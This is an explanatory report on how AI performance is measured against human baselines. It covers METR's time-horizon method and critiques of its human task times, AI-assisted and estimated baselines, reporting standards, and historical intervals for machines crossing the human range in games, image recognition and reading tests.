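The study's largest gap is that its interval of 1.15 to 4.37 doesn't account for chance in which experts took part, because the bootstrap resampled tasks and model runs but kept the experts' results fixed. A baseline defined as the best attempt can rise but not fall as more people join. Since the lower limit is close to 1, an interval that covered the choice of experts might well include parity. The study is good evidence that Opus 5.5 beat the best of these 24 people, but weaker evidence that it would beat the best of another 24.

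### AppSci-Bench: when the person uses AI

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) let its human baseliners use an AI assistant. The benchmark tests how well a model can build an AI agent for a business, such as one that checks invoices or answers bank customers' questions. The builder interviews a simulated business user, who reveals the detailed requirements only when asked. The researchers then score the finished agent on cases the builder has never seen.

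Two people attempted each of the seven tasks, with a soft limit of four hours. They could use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers compared them with Opus 4.8 working alone in their own test setup, with a three-hour limit, and averaged three successful builds for each task.

| Task | Two human attempts (%) | Human average (%) | Opus 4.8 average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
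| Checking invoices | 99, 99 | 99 | 72 |
| Reviewing documents for violations | 43, 66 | 54 | 35 |
| Airline customer service | 56, 68 | 62 | 61 |
| Bank customer service | 9, 21 | 15 | 9 |
| Summarising customer calls | 45, 74 | 60 | 64 |
| Answering questions about customer records | 51, 70 | 60 | 65 |
| Making slides | 43, 64 | 54 | 70 |

Across the seven tasks, people average 58% and the model 54%. The model would be ahead if only the weaker human attempt on each task counted (49% on average), and well behind if only the stronger one did (66%). The 4-point gap between people and the model comes entirely from the invoices task, without which both average 51%. The model scored 72% on invoices, but its three builds for that task had a spread of 38 points, so one of them probably went badly wrong.

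Two people are too few to give a useful confidence interval. On customer calls, the scores of 45% and 74% give a standard error of 14.5 points. Two observations leave the spread so uncertain that a 95% interval requires multiplying the standard error by 12.7, instead of the usual 2 or so, which gives plus or minus 184 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Srivastava and colleagues treat each human attempt as a comparison point, not a gold standard.

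Comparing only successful builds favours the model, since every model in the study, including Opus 4.8, produced some agents that failed basic checks. Using Claude Code may also favour the model, because Anthropic's models may work better with tools they were trained to use. The longer time limit favours people.

The benchmark's best headline score, 59.1% for Claude Opus 5, also can't be fairly compared with the human average of 58%. The headline score uses the lowest score on each test case across three builds. Srivastava and colleagues did not apply this demanding measure of reliability to people, nor did they compare Opus 5's average score with the human attempts.

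People worked with Opus 4.8, one of the models they were competing against, so their scores show roughly what a person adds to that model, not what people can do without AI. The scores also reflect differences in tools and time limits. People seem to have helped partly by asking better questions. They drew out 83% of the business user's requirements, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8 and 65% for the best model.

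An AI-assisted baseline is useful to an employer deciding whether to keep a person in charge of the work, but less useful for determining when AI passed people, because it changes with every new assistant. If a better model raises the assisted score as much as its own, the model may never pass the baseline, even if AI outperformed unaided people long ago. STREAM gives stability as one advantage of human baselines over comparisons with the latest models, and an AI-assisted baseline loses much of that stability.

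Using AI help can also affect how long people take. METR, a research organisation that times people on software tasks, let them use language models for some tasks. If this help speeds people up, the tasks appear shorter, and so do the longest tasks that a model can complete.

TasteVal offers a way to give people AI help and still get a clear human score. People and models had the same AI programmer, but people had to design and interpret the experiments themselves, because those were the skills being tested. This rule is hard to enforce when people work unsupervised at home.

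### Baselines that nobody measured

Some baselines, like MMLU's expert score, are estimates. WeirdML, a benchmark of 17 unusual machine-learning tasks, uses estimates of human working time because its creator couldn't afford to pay people to do the tasks. The creator instead asked four language models how long a typical AI researcher without AI help would need to reach each of five scores. The models were given the task descriptions and examples of earlier solutions. Their estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

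The creator then calculated each model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Time horizons rose from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling every 4.8 months. The creator had also made estimates for three of the tasks before looking at the language models' estimates. The creator's estimates were lower than the models' by a factor of about three for the easiest score and eight for the hardest.

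Such errors affect the length of time horizons much more than how fast they grow. If every estimate is too high by the same factor, every time horizon is too high by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. But at 4.8 months per doubling, a three- to eightfold error shifts the date at which models reach a given horizon by about 8 to 14 months. Because the gap between the two sets of estimates was larger for harder scores, adjusting for it also changed the doubling time, to 5.7 months. Even the adjusted figures depend on one person's guesses about three tasks, so they can't establish when a model matched a human working time.

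### What researchers should report

Readers can judge a baseline only if they know how the researchers measured it. STREAM, developed with advice from 23 experts, sets out what a developer's report should include, with a minimum standard and a fuller one for each item.

| Item | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number, qualifications and field of expertise | How researchers recruited them, and any likely bias |
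| Results | Suitable summary statistics | Uncertainty, the reason for choosing those statistics, and differences from the AI's test |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How researchers motivated people, and how long a typical question took |
| No human baseline | A reason for leaving it out and another point of comparison | Evidence for the reason, and why the alternative is valid |

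Under the STREAM reporting standard, details of the human baseline must appear in the developer's own report, even if another organisation ran the test. STREAM assesses only how well the baseline is reported, so a developer could get full credit for accurately describing a poor one.

The International Network's guide gives less detail on human baselines. It says they help show whether a score such as 10% is strong or weak, and that they "should themselves be statistically robust". It doesn't explain how to recruit, pay or test people, and it excludes expert-level assessments and the interpretation of results from its scope.

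Reporting falls well short of the STREAM standard. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares spring 2025 reports from three frontier developers with the standard. All three included some of the recommended details, but many were included inconsistently and a few were missing from every report. Benchmark creators often omit even the number of participants. Of the 101 image benchmarks in the *HumanVQA* audit, only 21 had both a human score and the number of people it was based on.

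## How can the time people need serve as the yardstick?

METR rates AI models by human working time instead of a test score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

### How METR calculates a horizon

The 2025 study used about 170 tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the shell script from a list of four file names, take people a few seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster.

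People attempt each task while a timer runs. METR discards the failed attempts and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If three people finish in 30, 60 and 120 minutes and a fourth fails after three hours, the task's length is the cube root of 30 × 60 × 120, or 60 minutes. The ordinary average of the three times would be 70 minutes.

Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and METR counts every run as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success p to the task's length t:

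p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))).

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is easier to read as odds:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β.

When t equals h, the odds are even and p is 50%.

Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of its runs on 15-minute tasks and 20% of its runs on four-hour tasks. Its odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:4, a factor of 16, while task length rises by the same factor, so β is 1 and each doubling of length halves the odds. The odds are even at the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, √(15 × 240) = 60 minutes, so the model has a one-hour horizon. The curve predicts success rates of 67% on half-hour tasks and 11% on eight-hour tasks.

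This model's 80% horizon is 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Success falls a little more gradually in the real data, where Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. METR has many tasks instead of two points, so it picks the h and β that make the observed results most likely. It also gives less weight to tasks that resemble each other, so each task in a family of four counts half as much as a task on its own.

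A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's success rate also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

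### Who set the times

The 2025 study drew on more than 800 human attempts totalling 2,529 hours. People succeeded in 236 of the 249 attempts (95%) at tasks that take seconds, but in only 286 of the 558 attempts (51%) at longer tasks. METR had no human baseline for 21 tasks and relied on researchers' estimates instead.

The baseliners were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They were domain experts, in the terms used for other baselines, but they were new to each task, and METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors.

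### Moving up a scale of hours

Each task length on this scale has its own crossing date, when a model first succeeds half the time at that length, so there is no single human baseline for models to pass. The pace of progress is how long models take to get from one length to another.

| Model | Year | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
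| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

The figures for GPT-2 and o3 come from Kwa and colleagues, and the one for GPT-5 comes from METR. The GPT-4 estimate is from Nguyen and Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and those for the two Claude models are from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR changed its tasks and its statistical method during this period, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.

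The last row reflects METR's update of November 2026, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite adds open-ended tasks that call for judgment and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for both the working-week figure and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

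At that rate, going from one-hour to eight-hour tasks takes three doublings, or about 11 months. Between 2019 and early 2025, horizons doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days, so the same increase would have taken about 20 months. The speed-up had probably started by 2024, since horizons doubled every 143 days among models released that year.

### Why the old suite gave out at 16 hours

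METR needs tasks that are too hard for a model in order to find the task length at which the model fails half the time. By early 2026, METR was running short of such tasks. The suite in use since January had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, counts 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

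A few tasks therefore had a large influence on the result. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. About 15% of the suite was public, and when METR left those tasks out, the horizon dropped from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks.

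The shape of the curve causes another problem. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record was now strictly better. Removing the few failures on easy tasks let the curve fall more steeply, so it reached 50% at a shorter task length. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

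On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The notice applied to the old suite, which had too few long tasks. The longer tasks in the November suite address that shortage, if their human completion times are accurate.

### How good are the human times?

Some of METR's conventions raise models' horizons and others lower them. Discarding failed human attempts lowers them, because it makes tasks look shorter. If a person gives up after six hours, the task would have taken them longer than that, but the average doesn't include this information. METR leaves failures out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for these failures raises models' horizons by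 28% to 47%. METR's use of the geometric mean has a similar but smaller effect, since the ordinary mean would lengthen tasks by about 25%.

Timing newcomers makes tasks look much longer. When METR had contractors fix issues in its own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain the code. AI agents' success rates were in line with the contractors' times, but lower than the maintainers' times would predict.

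An eight-hour task for a contractor could therefore take a maintainer between 27 minutes and 1 hour 36 minutes. A factor of 5 to 18 is 2.3 to 4.2 doublings. If the ratio held for tasks of every length, then at 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach an eight-hour horizon based on maintainers' times 8 to 15 months after reaching one based on contractors' times. This range is rough because the comparison comes from a small set of tasks at one organisation. Even so, someone deciding whether to hand work from an experienced employee to a model should be very cautious about using the date based on contractors' times.

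The longest tasks have the weakest measurements. METR (2026) measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January 2026 suite, and used estimates for the other 26. Individual measured times are noisy too. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of single attempts are within about a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of estimates are within a factor of four. An eight-hour task could therefore have an estimate of two hours or 32.

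Errors of this size probably exaggerate the top of the scale, because the longest estimates are disproportionately those that erred upward. METR estimated that removing the noise would shorten frontier horizons by about 30%, but couldn't rule out anything from 0% to 60%. In a cruder check, it capped every task at eight hours, and recent horizons fell by 10% to 15%.

### Should models have to match human reliability?

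A time horizon is measured at a fixed 50% success rate, but METR's human baseliners often failed at long tasks too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore proposes comparing each model with the baseliners' success rate at every task length.

A curve fitted to the human attempts puts people's success rate at about 22% on 16-hour tasks and equal to GPT-5's on 4.5-hour tasks. If GPT-5's curve has a typical slope, those two points put the baseliners' own 50% horizon at about 1.5 hours. Their horizon can be that short even though the same group set the length of the eight-hour tasks. A task is counted as eight hours long if the few people who finish it take that long, even when most people fail.

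By this comparison, GPT-5 had passed METR's baseliners at both the 50% and 80% levels by August 2025. The baseliners remained ahead on tasks longer than 4.5 hours because their success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer. In the essay's analysis, this crossover point is a model's human-relative horizon, and it doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

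The argument for this measure is that it requires of AI only what people can do. Extrapolating the human curve gives people a success rate of about 3% on month-long tasks of the kind METR's scale implies. If people can't reach 50% on such tasks, a model that also falls short of 50% could still outperform them.

METR replies that its baseliners had poor incentives to complete long tasks, so their failures are weak evidence of what people can achieve. The essay acknowledges this weakness but treats imperfect human data as better than a threshold with no link to human performance. If people's true success rate on 16-hour tasks is 80% instead of 22%, the essay's projected date for models to outperform people at every task length moves from September 2026 to April 2027.

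The 1.9-month doubling time also owes a lot to the way the measure works. Call the model's horizon and slope h₁ and β₁, and the people's h₂ and β₂. The two curves cross at a length t* given by

ln t* = (β₁ ln h₁ − β₂ ln h₂) / (β₁ − β₂).

With a horizon of 2.3 hours and a slope of 0.87 for the model, and 1.5 hours and 0.54 for people, the crossover comes at about 4.6 hours. If the model's slope flattens to 0.65 while its 50% horizon stays at 2.3 hours, the crossover moves to about 19 hours. If the two slopes become equal, the curves never cross and the model is ahead at every task length. A small change in reliability on long tasks can quadruple this measure or make it infinite. According to an addendum to the essay, Claude Opus 4.5 had effectively matched the human slope.

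It is right to compare models with human reliability, as other human baselines do. But METR designed its human attempts to measure how long tasks take, and nobody has yet paid a large group of people well enough to find out how often they can finish 16-hour tasks. GPT-5's result is best read as showing that it surpassed contractors working under METR's conditions.

### The doubling time holds up better than the horizons

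As with WeirdML's estimates, an error that affects every model equally leaves the doubling time almost unchanged, so Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the doubling time than in any single horizon. ErnestScribbler tested this in November 2026 by carrying the uncertainty in human times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 3.6 months per doubling, that shifts the date when models reach a given horizon by about four months.

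An error that grows with task length is more serious, because it changes the doubling time. Suppose METR is right about one-hour tasks, but its 16-hour tasks really take eight. Models that seemed to go through four doublings in 14.4 months would then have gone through only three, and the doubling time would be 4.8 months instead of 3.6. METR acknowledges that misjudging the long tasks could have distorted its estimate of the acceleration in 2025. The opposite error is also possible. If the strongest baseliners did the hardest tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they would for a typical baseliner, and true growth would be faster than measured. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and asked METR for the data.

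METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, however long the task is. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at UC Berkeley, dropped this assumption. They estimated the relationship between human time and difficulty from 26 models' results on the 228 tasks in METR's January suite.

Difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need over most of the range, but is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that can do a three-minute task therefore has a good chance of completing a 30-minute one. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The method used to estimate this curve also predicted success on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's formula did, mainly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

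This makes part of the past climb less impressive. A rise from 4 to 15 minutes is almost two doublings on METR's chart, but models at those two levels differ little in how often they succeed at tasks of any length. The climb from one hour to eight is outside the flat region, so the 11-month figure isn't inflated in this way. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, and when they estimated each model's ability directly and rescaled the results, they got almost the same chart as METR. But they warn that longer tasks could bring another flat or steep stretch. The November suite extends into that range, so its doubling time needs the same check.

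### Other domains and real work

Time horizons differ greatly between kinds of work. In 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied a similar method to nine existing benchmarks, often using estimates of how long the tasks take people.

| Domain | 50% horizon in 2025 | Approximate doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests and programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
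| Visual computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Not comparable | 20 months |

METR estimated that models' ability to use computers was about two years behind their ability in programming and mathematics. One possible reason was inaccurate mouse clicks, which accounted for 75% of the failures examined in the OSWorld paper. Models have since improved greatly at these tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed OSWorld's human baseline in March 2026.

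For some tasks the method doesn't work at all, because length hardly affects difficulty. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which would be almost useless as a measure of ability. Questions about a long video don't necessarily take more steps to answer, since the answer may depend on only a few moments. The price of freelance programming jobs was also a poor guide to whether OpenAI's o1 could do them, and METR doesn't know why.

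Real work is usually less tidy than METR's tasks, which come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a far larger gap in data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. It estimates from capability-index scores that the best model on 1 September 2026 would have an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. Comparing the same models on both sides reduces the ratios to 33 and 41.

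If the companies' task lengths reflect the speed of staff who know the code, the difference in speed between contractors and maintainers could account for a factor of 5 to 18 of that gap. Naam also calculates horizons from index scores instead of measuring them directly, at lengths where METR's own measurements were unreliable. But even after adjusting by the full factor of 18, OpenAI's internal horizon would be only a little more than half the estimate for the same model.

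Naam's finding about growth is harder to attribute to the choice of people, because a constant difference in human speed would not change the growth rate. OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Four months at one company is a short record, but it conflicts with the similar trends that Kwa and colleagues found for messy and tidy tasks. The 3.6-month doubling time may therefore apply only to work with clear instructions and a checkable result.

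## How long did machines take to cross the human range before large language models?

In October 2020, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, published five cases of how long machines took to cross the human range, the span from a beginner to the best person. Chess programs could play like a beginner by 1957, but none had a higher rating than the best human player until 2006. Go and draughts each took more than 30 years. In StarCraft, a strategy video game, programs took about 20 years to reach a high professional level. Programs that recognise what is in a photograph went from untrained to trained human level in three years.

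### Is the human range narrow?

The cases are relevant to an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for warning about superhuman AI. In *My Childhood Role Model*, a 2008 essay on the site Read the Sequences, he drew a long line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Albert Einstein all near its left end. He put the two people almost side by side because their brains have the same parts and differ only by minor genetic "tweaks", whereas a chimpanzee's brain differs much more from both in design.

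The essay gives no dates, but Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) illustrates the picture with a hypothetical timeline. An AI that reached mouse level in 2020 and chimpanzee level in 2030 might reach the average person's level on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's the next day. The more modest prediction is that machines will be inside the human range for far less time than they took to reach it.

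Katja Grace of AI Impacts took the opposite side in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015), turning from arguments about brain size to more direct evidence. If the human range is wide, machines should improve through it gradually, spending years better than some people and worse than others.

AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* also rejects the argument that machines should cross the human range quickly because human brains are similar. Harmful mutations enter the population in every generation, according to AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, so people would differ in ability however hard brains are to improve. Breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design. Similarly, a brain-dead person's brain can have much the same architecture as a healthy one, but nobody would conclude that building the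 healthy one is a small further step.

Direct measurements of human variation aren't enough to work out how long machines took to cross the human range. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study in which the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. A comment in *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* cites the psychologist David Wechsler, who found in 1935 that the best and worst of 1,000 people often differ only two- to threefold on abilities with a natural unit. Neither ratio measures how much engineering work lies between the two ends, so answering the question requires the record of actual machines.

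### Board games

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) measures the human range in Elo ratings, from about 800 for a beginner to 2,882 for Magnus Carlsen's peak. It dates the crossing from the Bernstein program of 1957, the first complete chess program, to Rybka 1.2, which was rated 2,902 in 2006, when the highest human rating was 2,851.

The evidence for the starting point is weak because it comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec that cites no source. Another unsourced graph puts a machine above 1,000 in about 1950. The end point is also debatable. If the crossing ended when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, it took 40 years, but winning one match doesn't establish a higher rating. The 2006 comparison sets a Swedish list of computer ratings beside human ratings, and the two may not be on exactly the same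 scale.

Judging by their ratings, chess programs improved at about the same rate after they passed the best human player as before. Between 1957 and 2006 the average gain was about 43 points a year. Over the next 14 years the best program's rating rose by 656 points, or about 47 a year, reaching 3,558 by July 2020.

There is less evidence on early Go programs, because they rarely played in human tournaments and so had no ratings. The first dates from 1968, but nobody knows how well it played. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) estimates that programs were above beginner level by 1987, based on informed guesses from a Go programmer and a Go wiki. They could have reached that level years earlier, so the paper gives the crossing time as "over 30 years" rather than a single figure.

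The end date is more certain. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017, and by October a new version had beaten the May version in 89 of 100 games. If results between players combine as they do in Elo ratings, the new version would beat Ke Jie more than half the time as long as the May version could beat him more than 11% of the time. Grace counts three further years of progress, but her count stops in 2020 because that is the date of the case study, so three years is a lower bound.

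Go programs spent most of those 30 years in the lower part of the human range. In 1997 the best program needed an 11-stone handicap in its favour to beat an 11-year-old, and as late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in an even game. Six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, 4–1. Yudkowsky's picture fits those six months, while Grace's fits the decades before them.

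AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) estimates that machines took about 38 years to cross the human range in draughts. The estimate starts in 1956, when Arthur Samuel demonstrated a program on television that could reportedly beat novices easily. AI Impacts is confident only that programs were past beginner level by the early 1960s, which gives a minimum of 33 years. The estimate ends in 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew with pancreatic cancer. Chinook took the title without winning a game, so it was close to the best player in 1994 but may not have been better. Most of the data come from Wikipedia, where AI Impacts found several discrepancies.

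Draughts programs reached a limit in 2007, 13 years after the Tinsley match, when researchers proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw and worked out a strategy that never loses. A program using that strategy can still get better at beating weak opponents, but it can't become any harder to beat.

### StarCraft, poker and photographs

The 20-year figure for StarCraft spans two different games. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, dates beginner level to the original game's release in 1998, based on private conversations with people who write programs for it. The period ends in December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional, Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 at the sequel, StarCraft II. Korzekwa labels this level superhuman in a table but claims only a "broadly high professional level" in the text, and Komincz was apparently 13th in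 that year's championship circuit.

AlphaStar's results also depend on how fast it is allowed to give commands. Its 2018 matches used one map, one of the game's three factions and a high limit on command speed. In October 2019 DeepMind reported that a newer version could beat 99.8% of human players, according to Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game Starcraft 2* (2019). It still couldn't reliably beat the remaining 0.2%. Korzekwa lists two more years of progress, again counting only up to the date of writing.

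Machines took a similar time to cross the human range in poker. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* counts 18 years in limit Texas hold 'em, from 1997, when the program Loki played better than average, to 2015, when Cepheus became effectively unbeatable. The crossing took roughly a decade if professional play is the upper limit, since Polaris, a program developed in 2007, beat a team of six professionals.

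Photographs are the exception. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled images, and its annual contest began in 2010. A system makes five guesses about each image and scores if one of them is right. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) bases its lower human level on five people (the researchers and a few friends), who scored 74% to 89% with a median of 81%. Its upper level comes from the better of two annotators, who had practised on a few hundred images and had an error rate of 5.1% on 1,500 test images.

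AlexNet, a neural network, passed the lower human level in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%, and a Microsoft system passed the upper human level in 2015 with 4.5%. Reaching the lower level had taken at least 14 years, counting from an early image-recognition network of 1998. After 2015, progress slowed but continued for at least five more years.

Both human levels are uncertain. If the lower level is instead the 11% error rate of the best of the five untrained people, the crossing starts in 2014 and takes about a year. The annotator's error rate has a standard error of about 0.6 points, as large as Microsoft's lead. About 6% of ImageNet's labels are also wrong, according to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, so at error rates this low, some of the human and machine answers counted as errors are probably correct.

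### What the old cases can settle

Crossings of 20 to 49 years are strong evidence against the version of the narrow-range view in which machines go from beginner to champion at any skill within days or months. They are weaker evidence about how wide the human range is compared with the range of ability below it. Chess programs spent almost no time below human beginners, but a beginner who barely looks one move ahead is already near the bottom of the chess scale. A mouse can't play chess, so chess can't measure the distance from mouse to person. Of the five cases, only ImageNet shows a long approach followed by a short crossing, the pattern expected under Yudkowsky's view, and its top human level was set by one practised volunteer.

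Calendar time also reflects both the difficulty of a climb and the resources people put into it. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky proposed describing chess progress as a function of computing power and the time engineers had spent on the programs. Chess ratings rise roughly linearly as computing power grows exponentially, so a steady climb over 49 years may reflect the steady growth of computing power during those years. The same climb would have taken less time with faster growth in computing power or more engineers.

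Better methods also matter. Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue, rated about 2,700, with Deep Rybka 3, a later program that reached 3,202 on about a fifth of the computing power. The difference in computing power was probably even larger, because his figure for Deep Blue seems to leave out the purpose-built chess chips that did much of its searching.

Slate Star Codex suggests that crossings may also take a long time because machines are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so their average falls inside the human range. For example, even after Deep Blue's win, people could exploit weaknesses in chess programs, and teams of a person and a computer could beat either alone. Slate Star Codex still calls it surprising that the average falls there so often.

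AI Impacts acknowledges that most of its cases are board games, that general intelligence might behave differently, and that human variation alone is weak evidence about the pace of AI. Yudkowsky has since agreed that he underestimated the distance between the village idiot and Einstein, though he puts it at less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. His estimate concerns general-purpose language models, whose progress through the human range is a separate case.

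### Reading tests and their short-lived baselines

From 2016, much of the comparison between people and machines shifted to reading tests. These tests usually had a single human baseline, so they show how long machines took to match it, but not how long they took to go from beginner to expert level.

SQuAD, which Stanford researchers released in June 2016, has more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages. Each answer is a stretch of text from the passage. The human scores on the leaderboard were 82.3% for exact matches and 91.2% for F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. In January 2018, 19 months after the release, systems from Microsoft and Alibaba passed the human exact-match score by less than half a point. By October 2018, models had passed the human F1 score too.

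The human score measured how well one crowd worker's answer matched other workers' answers. Most mismatches in the original study came from including or leaving out inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" instead of "movement of the monsoon trough". A person who understood the passage perfectly could lose marks this way, while a model could learn from tens of thousands of training examples where workers usually began and ended their answers.

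GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, appeared in April 2018 without an overall human baseline. Nangia and Bowman measured one in May 2019 and called it a conservative estimate. Their crowd workers learned each task from brief instructions and 20 examples, and averaged 87.1. The best model then scored 83.9. By early July a model had passed the human baseline with a score of 88.4, less than two months after the baseline was published and less than 15 months after GLUE appeared.

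The models had trained on far more than 20 examples, and GLUE's largest task supplied nearly 400,000. When Nangia and Bowman limited the language model BERT to small amounts of training data, it did much worse. So people were still better at learning these tasks from a few examples, an ability the headline scores didn't measure.

SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, came out in May 2019. The best model tested for the release scored nearly 20 points below the human score of 89.8. Microsoft's DeBERTa passed the human score 20 months later, in January 2021, with 90.3.

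By 2023, criticism of human baselines had become general. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi and colleagues criticised them for small samples of questions, faulty answer keys, low pay and poor reporting of who took part. These flaws are good reasons to doubt a lead of half a point, but they matter less for measuring how fast models passed the baselines, because scores were rising so quickly. On GLUE, raising the human baseline from 87.1 to 90 would have delayed models passing it by only about six months, to around the end of 2019.

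### Comparing the intervals

| Task | From | To | Time | Progress afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above best human rating, 2006 | 49 years | At least 14 years |
| Go | Above beginner by 1987 | Best player, 2017 | Over 30 years | At least 3 years |
| Draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Close to best player, 1994 | About 38 years | 13 years, until solved |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | High professional, 2018 | About 20 years | At least 2 years |
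| Limit hold 'em poker | Better than average, 1997 | Effectively unbeatable, 2015 | 18 years | Essentially solved |
| ImageNet | Untrained person, 2012 | Practised annotator, 2015 | 3 years | At least 5 years |
| SQuAD | Publication, June 2016 | Crowd workers (exact match), January 2018 | 19 months | – |
| GLUE | Publication, April 2018 | Crowd workers, by July 2019 | Under 15 months | – |
| SuperGLUE | Publication, May 2019 | Human baseline, January 2021 | 20 months | – |

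The last three rows measure a different interval from the others, so the drop from 49 years to 15 months greatly exaggerates the speed-up. ImageNet is a fairer comparison because it also has a publication date. Its images were published in 2009, and models passed the annotator about six years later, in 2015. Time to parity therefore fell by a factor of three to five between ImageNet and the reading tests.

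Machines took longer to cross the human range in chess and Go than in classifying photographs, partly because chess and Go have professionals who have trained since childhood, which raises the top of the human range. ImageNet classification has no such professionals. ImageNet and the reading tests also came with large sets of labelled examples, which suited the neural networks of the 2010s.

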